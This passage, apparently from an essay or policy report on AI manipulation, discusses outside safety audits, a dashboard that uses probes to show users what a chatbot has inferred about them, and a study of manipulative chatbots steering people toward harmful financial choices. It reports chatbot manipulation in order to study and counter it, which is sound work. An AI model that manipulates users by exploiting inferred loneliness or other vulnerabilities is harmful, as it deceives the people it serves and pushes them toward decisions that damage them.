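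Companies may be reluctant to give outsiders that much access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Laws that require audits would need to specify what auditors can see and whether they can publish it.

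The last alternative is to help people notice manipulation for themselves. Chen and colleagues designed the probes described in section 6 for a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them. The dashboard could reveal that a companion app has inferred that its user is lonely, but not how the app will use that inference. People may also notice manipulation and still be swayed by it. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, giving the manipulative chatbot a list of tactics made more people suspicious, but about as many switched to a harmful option as when the chatbot had no list.

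A second model could spot the warning signs for them. The woman could show it the suitor's messages and ask what he wants. It might point out that he has cancelled every meeting, that he writes most warmly on the nights she sounds lonely, and that his last three stories have ended with a bank problem. To do this, it would have to infer his motives and understand how his messages affect her, so restricting public access to this skill would also deny it to her.
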